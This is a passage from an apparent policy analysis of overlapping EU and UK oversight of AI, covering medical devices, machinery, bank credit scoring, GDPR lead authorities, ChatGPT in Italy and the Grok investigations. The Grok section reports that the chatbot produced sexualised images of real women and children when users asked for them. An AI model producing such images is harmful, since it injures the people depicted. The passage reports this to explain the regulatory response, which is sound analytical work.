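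The AI Act also gives companies a reason to seek certification before August 2028. Software already on the market by then does not have to meet the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that has sold a single unit by that date can keep selling the same model under this exemption. The mammogram company could therefore launch in July 2028 after a device assessment alone, and no notified body would have to review its training data under the AI Act unless the design changed significantly. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption's effect. The exemption also ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. But a rush to certify before the deadline would add to the notified bodies' workload while they are supposed to be preparing for AI assessments.

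### Where the rules stand in December 2026

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national device experts, and the AI Board, its counterpart for the AI Act, published joint answers to common questions about how the two laws fit together. The answers predate the 2026 amendment. More detailed guidelines on combining files are due in August 2027, and guidance on monitoring after sale is due the following month. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona were still calling for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

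Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text of the device-law revision. In early December 2026, Parliament's public health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Commission's proposal included the move to Section B that the Council had refused in May, and MedTech Europe has called the revision the "critical vehicle" for reopening the matter.

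If devices move to Section B, the Commission's power under Article 2(13) would no longer apply to them, because it covers only Section A products. Notified bodies would also no longer need an AI Act designation to assess most AI devices. They may still have to start hiring AI specialists and preparing their applications before they know the outcome, because waiting for the final text could make them miss the January 2028 deadline. If devices do move, these bodies may have paid for a designation that their device customers do not need.

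## Machinery and bank credit scoring in the European Union, where sector law or its supervisor takes over

For medical devices, the EU kept the AI Act's duties and had the existing assessors check them. It exempted machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. Banks remain under the Act, but their existing financial supervisors enforce it.

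### What still applies to machinery

A factory press may have a camera system that stops it when a hand gets too close. Because the maker intends the system to prevent injuries, it is a safety component. Until July 2026, the maker expected to have to meet both machinery law and the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Union's amending regulation then moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which lists products that meet AI requirements only through their own sector's rules. The legislators cited possible overlap between the two laws and the particular needs of machinery.

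A few AI Act articles still apply to the press. Article 6(1) determines whether the camera system is high-risk, but that label no longer brings the Act's duties. It mainly identifies the systems for which the Commission must write machinery rules. Article 60a lets a country allow tests of unfinished systems in real workplaces, under a plan agreed between the maker and the responsible authority. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other sector laws, but also cover systems already on sale and reviews of the Act. Articles 57 to 59 cover *regulatory sandboxes*, in which a company develops a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. They will apply to machinery only once machinery law contains the AI requirements.

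The exemption covers only systems that are high-risk because of product law. If the maker sold a version of the camera system that also rated workers' performance, the AI Act should apply in full to that use, because the Act lists it separately as high-risk.

### What the Commission must carry over

The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law through delegated acts, binding rules it will also use to limit duties for medical devices. The requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which medical devices must also meet and which cover matters such as training data and human oversight. They must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality systems, log storage, monitoring after sale and serious incident reports. The maker of the press might then have to show that its training images include gloved and dirty hands as well as clean ones, and to report an injury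 that the camera system should have prevented.

The instruction for machinery is stricter than the one for aircraft in the same regulation. The Commission's new machinery rules must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties begin for products that stayed in Section A. When the Commission writes aviation rules, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but it has no deadline.

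The machinery list omits the duties of users such as the factory, as with other Section B products, although workplace safety law still applies. It also omits Article 25, which requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's maker. If the press maker bought its image-recognition model from another firm, it would have to negotiate for that information and access.

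### Whether a late rule would leave a gap

The legislators chose the 2028 date to avoid what a recital calls a "legal gap". However, nothing in the amendment would restore the AI Act's duties if the Commission missed that date. Machinery would stay in Section B, and makers would have to meet only the requirements already in machinery law.

The gap would be partial, because a new EU regulation on machinery, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. If the press's camera system were such a component, a notified body would still check whether the press stops when a hand is in the way, but it would have no detailed rule on training data to apply.

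Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a machinery act and can extend this by two more. To meet the deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by 2 June 2028, or by 2 April if either institution used the extension. The amendment sets no earlier date for adoption, so makers could learn the final requirements only weeks before they had to comply. An objection in the last month would itself create the gap.

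The legislators prepared for late technical standards. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker can follow the AI Act's standards, and authorities will presume that its AI meets the new machinery requirements. This fallback would not help if the delegated act were late, because there would be no new requirements to meet. It also depends on the AI Act's standards, which are already late.

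### The financial supervisor as AI regulator

A bank's credit-scoring model uses data such as income and past debts to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), a survey by the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national banking supervisors, puts the share of EU banks already using AI for some purpose at 92%, with the rest testing or discussing it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that could deny people a loan as an example of high-risk use.

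The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The Act lets the makers of most systems it lists as high-risk do the conformity assessment themselves, so no notified body will examine a credit-scoring model before it is used. If a bank builds its own model, its supervisor may be the first outsider to check it against the Act, probably after the bank has begun using it.

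Under Article 74(6), the national authority responsible for a bank's financial supervision is also the market surveillance authority for its high-risk AI, if the bank uses the system in direct connection with its financial services. The credit model meets this condition, but a tool the bank uses to sort job applications does not, so another authority would normally oversee that tool. The European Commission's *Article 74* also lets a country choose a different authority for banks if it ensures coordination.

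The role gives the supervisor new powers to demand the model's documentation and its training, validation and test data. It can also see the source code if it needs to and other tests have proved insufficient. A recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows supervisors to build these checks into their existing procedures for banks.

Other bodies can act on the same model:

| Body | What it would examine | Main limit |
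|---|---|---|
| National financial supervisor | Compliance with the AI Act | Covers only AI tied to financial services |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Whether the bank's models and lending put its finances at risk | Cannot enforce the AI Act |
| Data-protection authority | Use of personal data and automated decisions | Acts under the GDPR, unless the country gives it an AI Act role |
| Equality body | Discrimination against applicants | Gets the AI Act file through the market surveillance authority |

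### Banking law and the ECB's objections

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA also told the Commission that financial law already addresses key requirements of the AI Act. The legislators had already accepted this for some duties. For example, a bank that monitors its AI under banking rules on internal governance counts as meeting the AI Act's monitoring duty for users.

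The comparison covers legal requirements, which banks may not yet fully meet. Linklaters also reports that the ECB, which directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, found only a few examples of firms that had effectively applied data-management standards and adapted them to AI models.

In its opinion on the draft amendment to the AI Act, the European Central Bank (2026) warned that the banking supervisor and the market surveillance authority could give a bank conflicting guidance. Banks may use *internal models* to calculate how much capital they need to cover possible losses. The AI Act does not treat these models as high-risk, but banking law requires them to play an essential part in loan approval, which ties them closely to the credit-scoring models that the Act does cover. The ECB expects the two supervisors to assess each model at different times. For instance, the banking supervisor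 might approve an internal model that uses postcodes to predict losses, and the market surveillance authority might later tell the bank to stop using postcodes because they disadvantage a minority.

The EBA and the ECB can both be right, since the texts of two laws may be compatible even when two supervisors disagree about the same bank. The ECB wanted supervisors to exchange information better but conceded that this would not fix the underlying problem.

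At present the AI Act provides mainly for information to go to the ECB. National authorities that police banks' AI should report to it without delay anything relevant to its work. The ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to send information back, because banking supervisors in general "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the Act themselves. The legislators left Article 74 unchanged. ECB inspectors who noticed that a bank had no bias tests for its credit model might therefore be unsure whether they could tell the authority that enforces the requirement.

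The legislators also did not adopt the ECB's proposal to exclude simple statistical methods, such as logistic regression, from the high-risk rules for credit scoring. The ECB argued that such models are easy to explain and that supervisors already scrutinise them. Both points are fair, but a simple model trained on biased lending records can still treat applicants unfairly, even if the unfairness is easier to find.

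Two years earlier, when the Act was nearly finished, a policy-maker had warned that the Commission's new role could also clash with the ECB's regulation of model risk (Clancy, 2024, *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*). The amended Act reduces that risk by keeping AI systems that banks provide themselves outside the AI Office's exclusive powers, but it does not remove it. If a company built a scoring tool on its own general-purpose model and sold it to a bank, the AI Office would supervise the company and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank.

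### The SCHUFA ruling

The data-protection authority's power over credit scoring grew in December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency to explain her score and delete data that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She challenged that decision in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

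Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. On SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court closed this gap by applying Article 22 to SCHUFA.

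Such scoring is now lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The same restriction applies to a bank that lets its own model decide. The data-protection authority may therefore ask whether loan officers make the decisions or just accept the score. The financial supervisor will ask a similar question under the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing the model can understand and overrule it. Both might want the same records of how often staff depart from the score. The AI Act does not affect the GDPR, so a bank could satisfy one authority and still fail with the other.

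The ruling also draws attention to SCHUFA's unclear position under Article 74(6), because the agency supplies banks but is not one. The article covers high-risk systems that financial institutions use, so the financial supervisor could claim responsibility for the agency's scoring model. A country's general AI authority could claim it too, or each could leave the agency to the other.

### How an equality body gets the file

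If women complain to a national equality body that a bank gives them lower scores than men with similar finances, the body needs the bank's bias tests to investigate. Article 77 of the AI Act originally let rights bodies request the documentation themselves and inform the market surveillance authority that they had done so. Under the 2026 version, they ask that authority, which for a credit model is normally the financial supervisor. The authority must provide whatever they need for their work, obtaining it from the bank if necessary. If the documents are not enough, the equality body can ask the authority to have the system tested.

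The change gives banks one place to send their AI files, and the two authorities must now help each other. It also makes the equality body depend on the supervisor, which must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline under the article. The equality body can still question the bank directly under other laws, which will matter more in countries where that power is strong. For now it may have little to request, because banks do not have to produce the high-risk documentation until December 2027.

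Data-protection authorities can also use Article 77. That article is not among those that still apply to machinery, so a rights body investigating the factory press would have to rely on other laws.

### Many national authorities or few

Each country decides how many authorities will oversee AI. Ireland had about 15 by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025), and its central bank is one of them. Denmark named three: its digital government agency, its data-protection authority and the administration of its courts. Italy has four market surveillance authorities: its cybersecurity agency in the general role, and the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators for finance. Ireland and Italy therefore both kept the arrangement in Article 74(6), although their structures differ.

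In *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the law firm CMS warns of fragmented regulation. The 2,000 figure probably includes many local bodies that already police product safety, so it is a poor guide to how many will ever examine a credit model.

The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each country to name one of its market surveillance authorities as a *single point of contact*. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, which normally regulates telecoms and energy. According to its *Single Point of Contact*, the agency is the central contact for the AI Office and for authorities in other EU countries. The role does not include deciding whether a bank has broken the law.

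Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found from public records that, a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had not announced any and 21 had yet to submit a national law to implement the Act. The study attributed the delays to disputes over which body should get which powers, as in France, to slow legislatures, as in Luxembourg, and to politics, as in Germany, which held an early election that year. The 14 countries with a published plan or draft mostly gave the work to several existing bodies and created few new ones.

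EU countries were still slow to name their authorities. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contacts for only eight countries, three of them provisional, though others may have chosen authorities without appearing on the list. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court, but the postponement of the high-risk duties has given late countries more time.

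The delay may matter less for banks than for other users of AI, because they already have supervisors and Article 74(6) designates those supervisors by default. A company that sells hiring software has no such regulator.

### Expertise, consistency and attention

Financial supervisors are probably better prepared than machinery inspectors to judge AI. They have examined banks' statistical models for years and can already ask how a model treats missing data or whether it still works after a recession. Machinery inspectors know how presses injure people, but fewer of them will have assessed a trained model. The amended AI Act's list of codes for notified bodies has no entry for machinery, so any requirement that assessors understand AI will have to come from machinery law.

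Either regulator may lack information held elsewhere. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which examines financial services in the UK among other fields, argues that no company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses. Article 25 of the AI Act gives some help with this to a bank that builds on someone else's model, but not to the machinery maker.

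Keeping banks under the AI Act should produce more consistent rules, because a credit model and a hiring tool have to meet the same requirements on training data, even if different authorities interpret them. To support this consistency, the amendment requires a national AI authority that plans guidance on a field covered by other EU law to consult that field's authorities "as appropriate". The requirements for machinery could drift from the AI Act's, because the Commission will write them separately and later changes to the Act would not automatically apply to machinery.

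A financial supervisor may treat AI as a side issue. Its main work is to keep banks solvent and markets orderly, and a model that rejects too many reliable applicants from one group may threaten neither. The American dam regulator treated fish as a side issue before 1986. The ECB has remarked that banking supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue AI Act breaches, but it was referring to supervisors without the legal task of doing so. The remark does not prove that supervisors given that task will neglect it. They will still have to staff the work from their existing budgets unless their governments provide more money.

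Machinery inspectors face less of a conflict, because their job is to prevent dangers such as an AI system failing to see a hand. The greater risk in machinery is that the Commission writes weak requirements. In banking, an equality body could push a reluctant supervisor, and it can obtain documents and request tests. But it has less power than the American fish agencies, because the supervisor, unlike the dam regulator, does not have to either adopt its recommendations or publish reasons for refusing them.

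## ChatGPT and Grok in Europe, under a lead authority and several others

A chatbot can have users in all 27 EU countries while its maker has one European office, or none. The GDPR deals with this by making one national authority the *lead supervisory authority* for a company's cross-border use of personal data and letting the other authorities object to its decisions. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT became popular, so it had no lead authority.

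### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for opting out of having one's data used in training, and a question about users' ages.

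The order covered only Italy, because without a lead authority each regulator is responsible for its own territory. Spain opened an investigation in April, several German state authorities sent OpenAI questions, and Poland opened a case in September after a complaint. Much of this work was duplicated, since the authorities were asking whether OpenAI could lawfully collect personal data from the web and whether it respected people's rights over that data.

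The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, set up a task force in April 2023 to reduce the repetition. Its members exchanged information and agreed on a common questionnaire, but the task force had no power to decide the cases. Its May 2024 report gave only preliminary views, including that OpenAI could not excuse a breach of the GDPR by claiming that compliance was technically impossible.

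### How the lead authority decides, and how others overrule it

The lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead. Appointing a representative in the EU, as OpenAI had done by 2023, does not give a non-EU company a lead authority.

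If a Spanish user complains about a chatbot company with its main establishment in Ireland, the Spanish authority passes the complaint to the Irish one, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned. Those authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection, for example that the draft overlooks a breach or proposes too small a fine. If the Irish authority accepts the objection, it circulates a new draft for two weeks. If it does not, the dispute goes to the Board, which normally has one month, or two in a complex case, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough. The Board's decision binds the Irish authority, which has a month to issue the final decision.

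An objection under the GDPR is stronger than an American fish agency's recommendation on a dam, because the lead authority cannot reject it on its own.

The other authorities can also handle a purely local case themselves if the lead does not take it over. In an emergency, they can act alone to impose measures in their own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used the emergency power in July 2023 against Meta's targeted advertising. In October the Board told the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

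### The Italian fine and the move to Ireland

OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data on 15 February 2024, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. Italy's Garante kept the part of its case about earlier conduct. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT uses personal data. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach. The Garante sent the file to Ireland so the Irish commission could examine any violations that had continued after the move.

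OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided security, and annulled it a year later. The clearest results of the Italian case are therefore still the changes OpenAI made in the first month, under the threat of staying offline.

The move did not necessarily help OpenAI escape scrutiny, since Ireland has imposed some of the GDPR's largest fines. But it shows that a company can change its lead authority by reorganising itself, and that doing so can split a case between two authorities. The Garante had spent almost a year on ChatGPT by then, and the Irish authority had to take up the continuing questions from the Garante's file.

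A single lead saves other authorities work, but it also means that everyone waits for one office. Three large Irish cases give an idea of the time involved:

| Case | Start | Final decision | Time taken | What the other authorities changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information | December 2018 | September 2021 | 2 years 9 months | The Board's ruling raised a proposed fine of at most €50 million to €225 million |
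| Facebook's and Instagram's basis for targeted advertising | Complaints in May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months | The Board rejected Ireland's view that a user contract could justify the advertising |
| TikTok's transfers of data to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months | Nothing; no authority objected |

These were contested cases against very large companies, so they are not typical of the Irish authority's work. In the WhatsApp case, Ireland took two years to produce a draft decision, and the objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision took about nine months more. Without the other authorities' right to object, most of the delay would have remained and the fine would have been much lower.

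The EU has since passed a regulation that gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It applies from April 2027, so it will do little for cases already open, including those about Grok.

### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The lead authority system settles disputes among data-protection authorities. It has no rules for other kinds of regulators that need to interpret the GDPR in their own cases, as Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, did when it investigated Facebook.

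In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt decided that Facebook was abusing its dominant position. To use the network, people had to let the company combine their Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The authority argued that this breached the GDPR and that a company without such market power could not have imposed these terms. Facebook, now Meta, appealed to a court in Düsseldorf, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR, given that Ireland's data protection authority was Meta's lead authority.

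The Court answered in July 2023 that it may, if the finding is necessary to establish an abuse. The competition authority does not thereby take over the data-protection authority's job, because it cannot enforce the GDPR and uses the finding only to apply competition law. But the EU treaties require public authorities to cooperate sincerely, and the Court derived a consultation duty from that principle. What the competition authority must do depends on how far the data-protection side has got:

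| Position on the data-protection side | What the competition authority must do |
|---|---|
| A data-protection authority or the Court of Justice has already ruled on the same or similar conduct | Accept that ruling on the GDPR, but draw its own conclusions under competition law |
| A ruling exists, but its scope is unclear | Consult the responsible authorities |
| They are still investigating the same or similar conduct | Consult them and find out whether to wait |
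| They have neither ruled nor begun to investigate, but the competition authority suspects a breach | Consult them before going on |
| They do not reply within a reasonable time, or do not object | Continue its own investigation |

The consulted authority must also respond within a reasonable time, which the Court did not define. It must either provide information that resolves the doubt or say whether it intends to open its own procedure with the other data-protection authorities.

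The Bundeskartellamt had already met the standard when the Court set it. In late 2018 it contacted the German federal data-protection commissioner, the Hamburg authority and the Irish one. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and did not object to its case. Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024, after changing its settings, and the Bundeskartellamt closed the case.

The arrangement limits contradictions without giving either regulator a veto. A data-protection ruling binds the competition authority on the meaning of the GDPR, but a data-protection authority cannot stop a competition case by not answering a letter. This helps prevent each regulator from waiting for the other. However, if the Irish regulator says it has a case under way, the competition authority might have to wait years, judging by the Irish cases above.

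Under the ruling, if a dominant search company required its users to let it train a chatbot on their searches, a competition authority could treat the condition as an abuse. The competition authority would first have to ask the company's lead authority whether the training was lawful.

### The Grok investigations

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which bought the social network X in March 2025. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

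Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, acted first. It contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a case a week later (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission, which polices the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, then opened an investigation into Grok and extended an older case about how X selects the posts people see (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 February Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, announced its own investigations (ICO, 2026). Ireland's privacy regulator, the lead authority for X, followed two weeks later (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

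| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Law | Main question | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January, against X | Online Safety Act 2023 | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly? | Narrowed the case on 14 October; no finding yet |
| European Commission | 26 January, against X | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok, and report on them before launch? | Still undecided on 3 December |
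| ICO | 3 February, against X and xAI | UK data-protection law | Did the companies use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? | Opened formal investigations |
| Data Protection Commission | 17 February, against X | GDPR | Did X comply when Grok created and X published sexualised images of people in Europe? | Opened a formal inquiry |

As of early December 2026, none of the four is known to have made a finding against X over the images. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case, but that decision concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and other transparency failings (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

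In January the Commission also ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, as Tsimitakis (2026) reported in *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. It could have imposed interim measures but saw no need for immediate action because X had been adjusting its filters, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

### What the four authorities examined twice

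Because Britain has left the EU, Ofcom and the Commission had to repeat some of each other's work. Both wanted to know whether X had assessed the danger of adding an image tool to a social network, and neither could rely on the other's answer.

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, X has to assess and reduce the risks that its service creates for society. The GDPR requires companies to assess the impact of risky uses of personal data before they begin and to build data protection into the design. The Commission and the Irish authority are therefore both likely to ask for X's pre-launch risk assessments and records of how Grok's filters worked.

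The two cases still differ somewhat in scope. The Irish authority's powers depend on personal data, so a convincing image of an invented child may be outside its case. The Commission can consider any illegal content, as well as the effects on gender-based violence and mental health, but it cannot decide whether X had a legal basis for feeding someone's photograph into a model. The Irish authority had been looking at Grok since April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts as training data.

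When the Commission opens formal proceedings under the DSA, national authorities lose their DSA powers over the same suspected breaches, as PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* explains. This prevents one kind of duplication, but privacy authorities keep their powers, which come from a different law.

All four authorities opened their cases after the images had spread. The DSA requires large platforms to report on their risks every year, so the Commission should already have had an assessment of Grok. But none of the three annual reports X had filed mentioned it, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two services and argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system. In one report, X also classed the spread of child sexual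 abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok was left out even though a regulator had the power to act, because the company decided which of its services to describe.

### How the British pair divided the case

The two British regulators have no lead authority between them. Ofcom must consult the Information Commissioner when it writes its codes of practice, and both belong to a voluntary forum of digital regulators. In the Grok case they contacted X within two days of each other. The Information Commissioner first did so on 7 January, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026).

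In an update on the day the ICO opened its case, Ofcom (2026) said the two regulators were in close contact and explained how their cases differed. Ofcom was examining the spread of images on X. The ICO would examine how the companies had developed and deployed Grok, whether they had used personal data lawfully, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images.

This division was useful mainly because of a gap in Ofcom's powers. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web, unless the chatbot can produce pornography. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, only whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornographic material. The ICO's case covered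 more because data-protection law applies to xAI whether or not users can share what Grok produces.

Part of the gap remained. If someone used the standalone service to make an image of a child who does not exist, Ofcom would have no power over the tool's safeguards, and the ICO might have no personal data to act on. Possessing the image was already a crime, but criminal law mostly applies to the user. Ofcom pointed out that only the government and Parliament could change its powers.

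In February and March, Ofcom tested X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By October it had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes open pornographic posts that X was supposed to restrict, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom then dropped the child-protection part of the case, without a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. After nine months Ofcom was still gathering evidence, although it had said in February that such cases typically take months.

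### What Article 75 changed

The AI Act was of little use when the Grok images spread, because it had no specific ban on tools that digitally undress people and the Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 addressed both the missing ban and the question of who would enforce it.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 forbids companies to sell AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers other systems, including chatbots, if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

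The new Article 75 makes the AI Office the only enforcer of the AI Act for two kinds of systems. The first consists of systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on that of another company in the same corporate group. The second consists of systems, such as Grok inside X, that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one themselves. The DSA sets the threshold for "very large" at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission designates the services.

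The first group has exceptions, where national authorities keep control:

- AI connected with products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic
- systems provided by police, border authorities and, under the arrangement for financial supervisors, banks
- systems for the administration of justice

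In the article, these exceptions apply only to the first group. On a literal reading, the AI Office would oversee a high-risk tool built into a very large platform even if the tool's subject was on the list. The legislators did not explain how that fits with their stated reasons for protecting specialist supervisors.

The AI Office's exclusive power applies to the company that provides the system and to users within its corporate group. If a Portuguese employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, the Portuguese authorities supervise the employer and the AI Office supervises OpenAI. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, national authorities supervise the firm's tool. When the firm will not or cannot provide information about the underlying model, those authorities can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

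### Four months to answer

National authorities can still ask the AI Office to act. An authority that has good reason to suspect a breach sends a request through its country's single point of contact, naming the company and setting out the facts and the rules at issue. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must either say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. If it opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome. It must also warn a national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system in that authority's market.

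The four-month deadline applies only to the AI Office's reply, so the office could accept a case on the last day and then take years to decide it. A national authority that disagrees with a refusal has no equivalent of the GDPR's objection procedure, in which the Board can overrule the lead authority.

Italy's response to ChatGPT would have gone differently under this procedure. The Garante acted ten days after the data leak. An AI Act authority with similar worries about a chatbot's safeguards would have to write a reasoned request and might wait until the summer for an answer. The AI Office can act faster on its own initiative, but no national authority can force it to. Privacy authorities keep their emergency powers under the GDPR, but these would not help with dangers unrelated to personal data.

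### Limits on sharing evidence and on double punishment

For AI inside a very large platform, the legislators want the Commission to look first at the DSA's risk reports and audits. Officials enforcing the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether a system breaches one of the AI Act's bans. In the Grok case, this would have depended on X mentioning Grok in its reports.

The two teams cannot freely pool their evidence, even though both work for the Commission. The recitals allow the Commission to use information obtained under one law for the other only if the company agrees, and a separate article restricts the information the AI Office collects to the purposes of the AI Act. A company that answers one team's questions should be able to trust that its answers will be used only for the purpose for which it gave them. If X refused consent, the Commission would have to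 duplicate some work, requesting the same filter tests under each law and keeping two files.

The same missing safeguard can also lead to several fines. The maximum is 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaking one of the AI Act's bans, 6% under the DSA and 4% under the GDPR, or 17% in total if authorities imposed all three in full. EU law has a principle against punishing someone twice for the same offence, known as *ne bis in idem*.

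The Court of Justice explained in 2022 how the bar on double punishment applies when regulators overlap. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost over its discount system, and the country's competition authority later fined it over the same system. The Court allowed a second proceeding if the two laws have different aims, clear rules make the duplication predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate to the offence.

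The amending regulation follows the same reasoning. Authorities should exchange views regularly and take account of fines that others have imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, once those decisions are final. Waiting for a final decision may weaken the rule, because large companies usually challenge their fines and the court cases take years. If X appealed a DSA fine, the AI Office might have to set its own fine before it knew whether the first would be upheld. The rule also has to work alongside criminal law, and French prosecutors are investigating X as well.

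### For and against a single enforcer

The best argument for centralising oversight is that one regulator can examine the whole system. A chatbot may generate images that undress people because of its training data, its filters or the way a platform lets users access it. In the Grok case, one owner controlled all three, yet Ofcom could examine only the platform. The AI Office supervises the model, the chatbot and the platform's use of it, so a company is less able to blame a part that the regulator cannot inspect.

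A single enforcer also avoids a repeat of 2023, when one authority after another sent OpenAI similar questions. It should produce one interpretation of the new ban instead of 27, and smaller countries do not have to hire specialists in frontier models. Many governments were late even to name their AI authorities.

If the AI Office overlooks a problem or decides not to pursue it, no other authority can enforce the AI Act against the company. The GDPR also concentrates cases in one lead authority, but the other authorities can correct it, as they did in the WhatsApp case. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, other authorities have little power to correct the AI Office.

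Staffing matters more for the same reason. The legislators required "adequate resources" for the AI Office but left the amount to the ordinary budget. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that governments struggle to provide the expertise and money needed to supervise AI agents. They also expect agents to blur the line between the AI Office's responsibilities and those of national authorities, perhaps delaying intervention. That seems likely when one company's agent runs on another's model and acts through a third company's services. Article 75 divides cases by who owns the model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is or where it causes harm.

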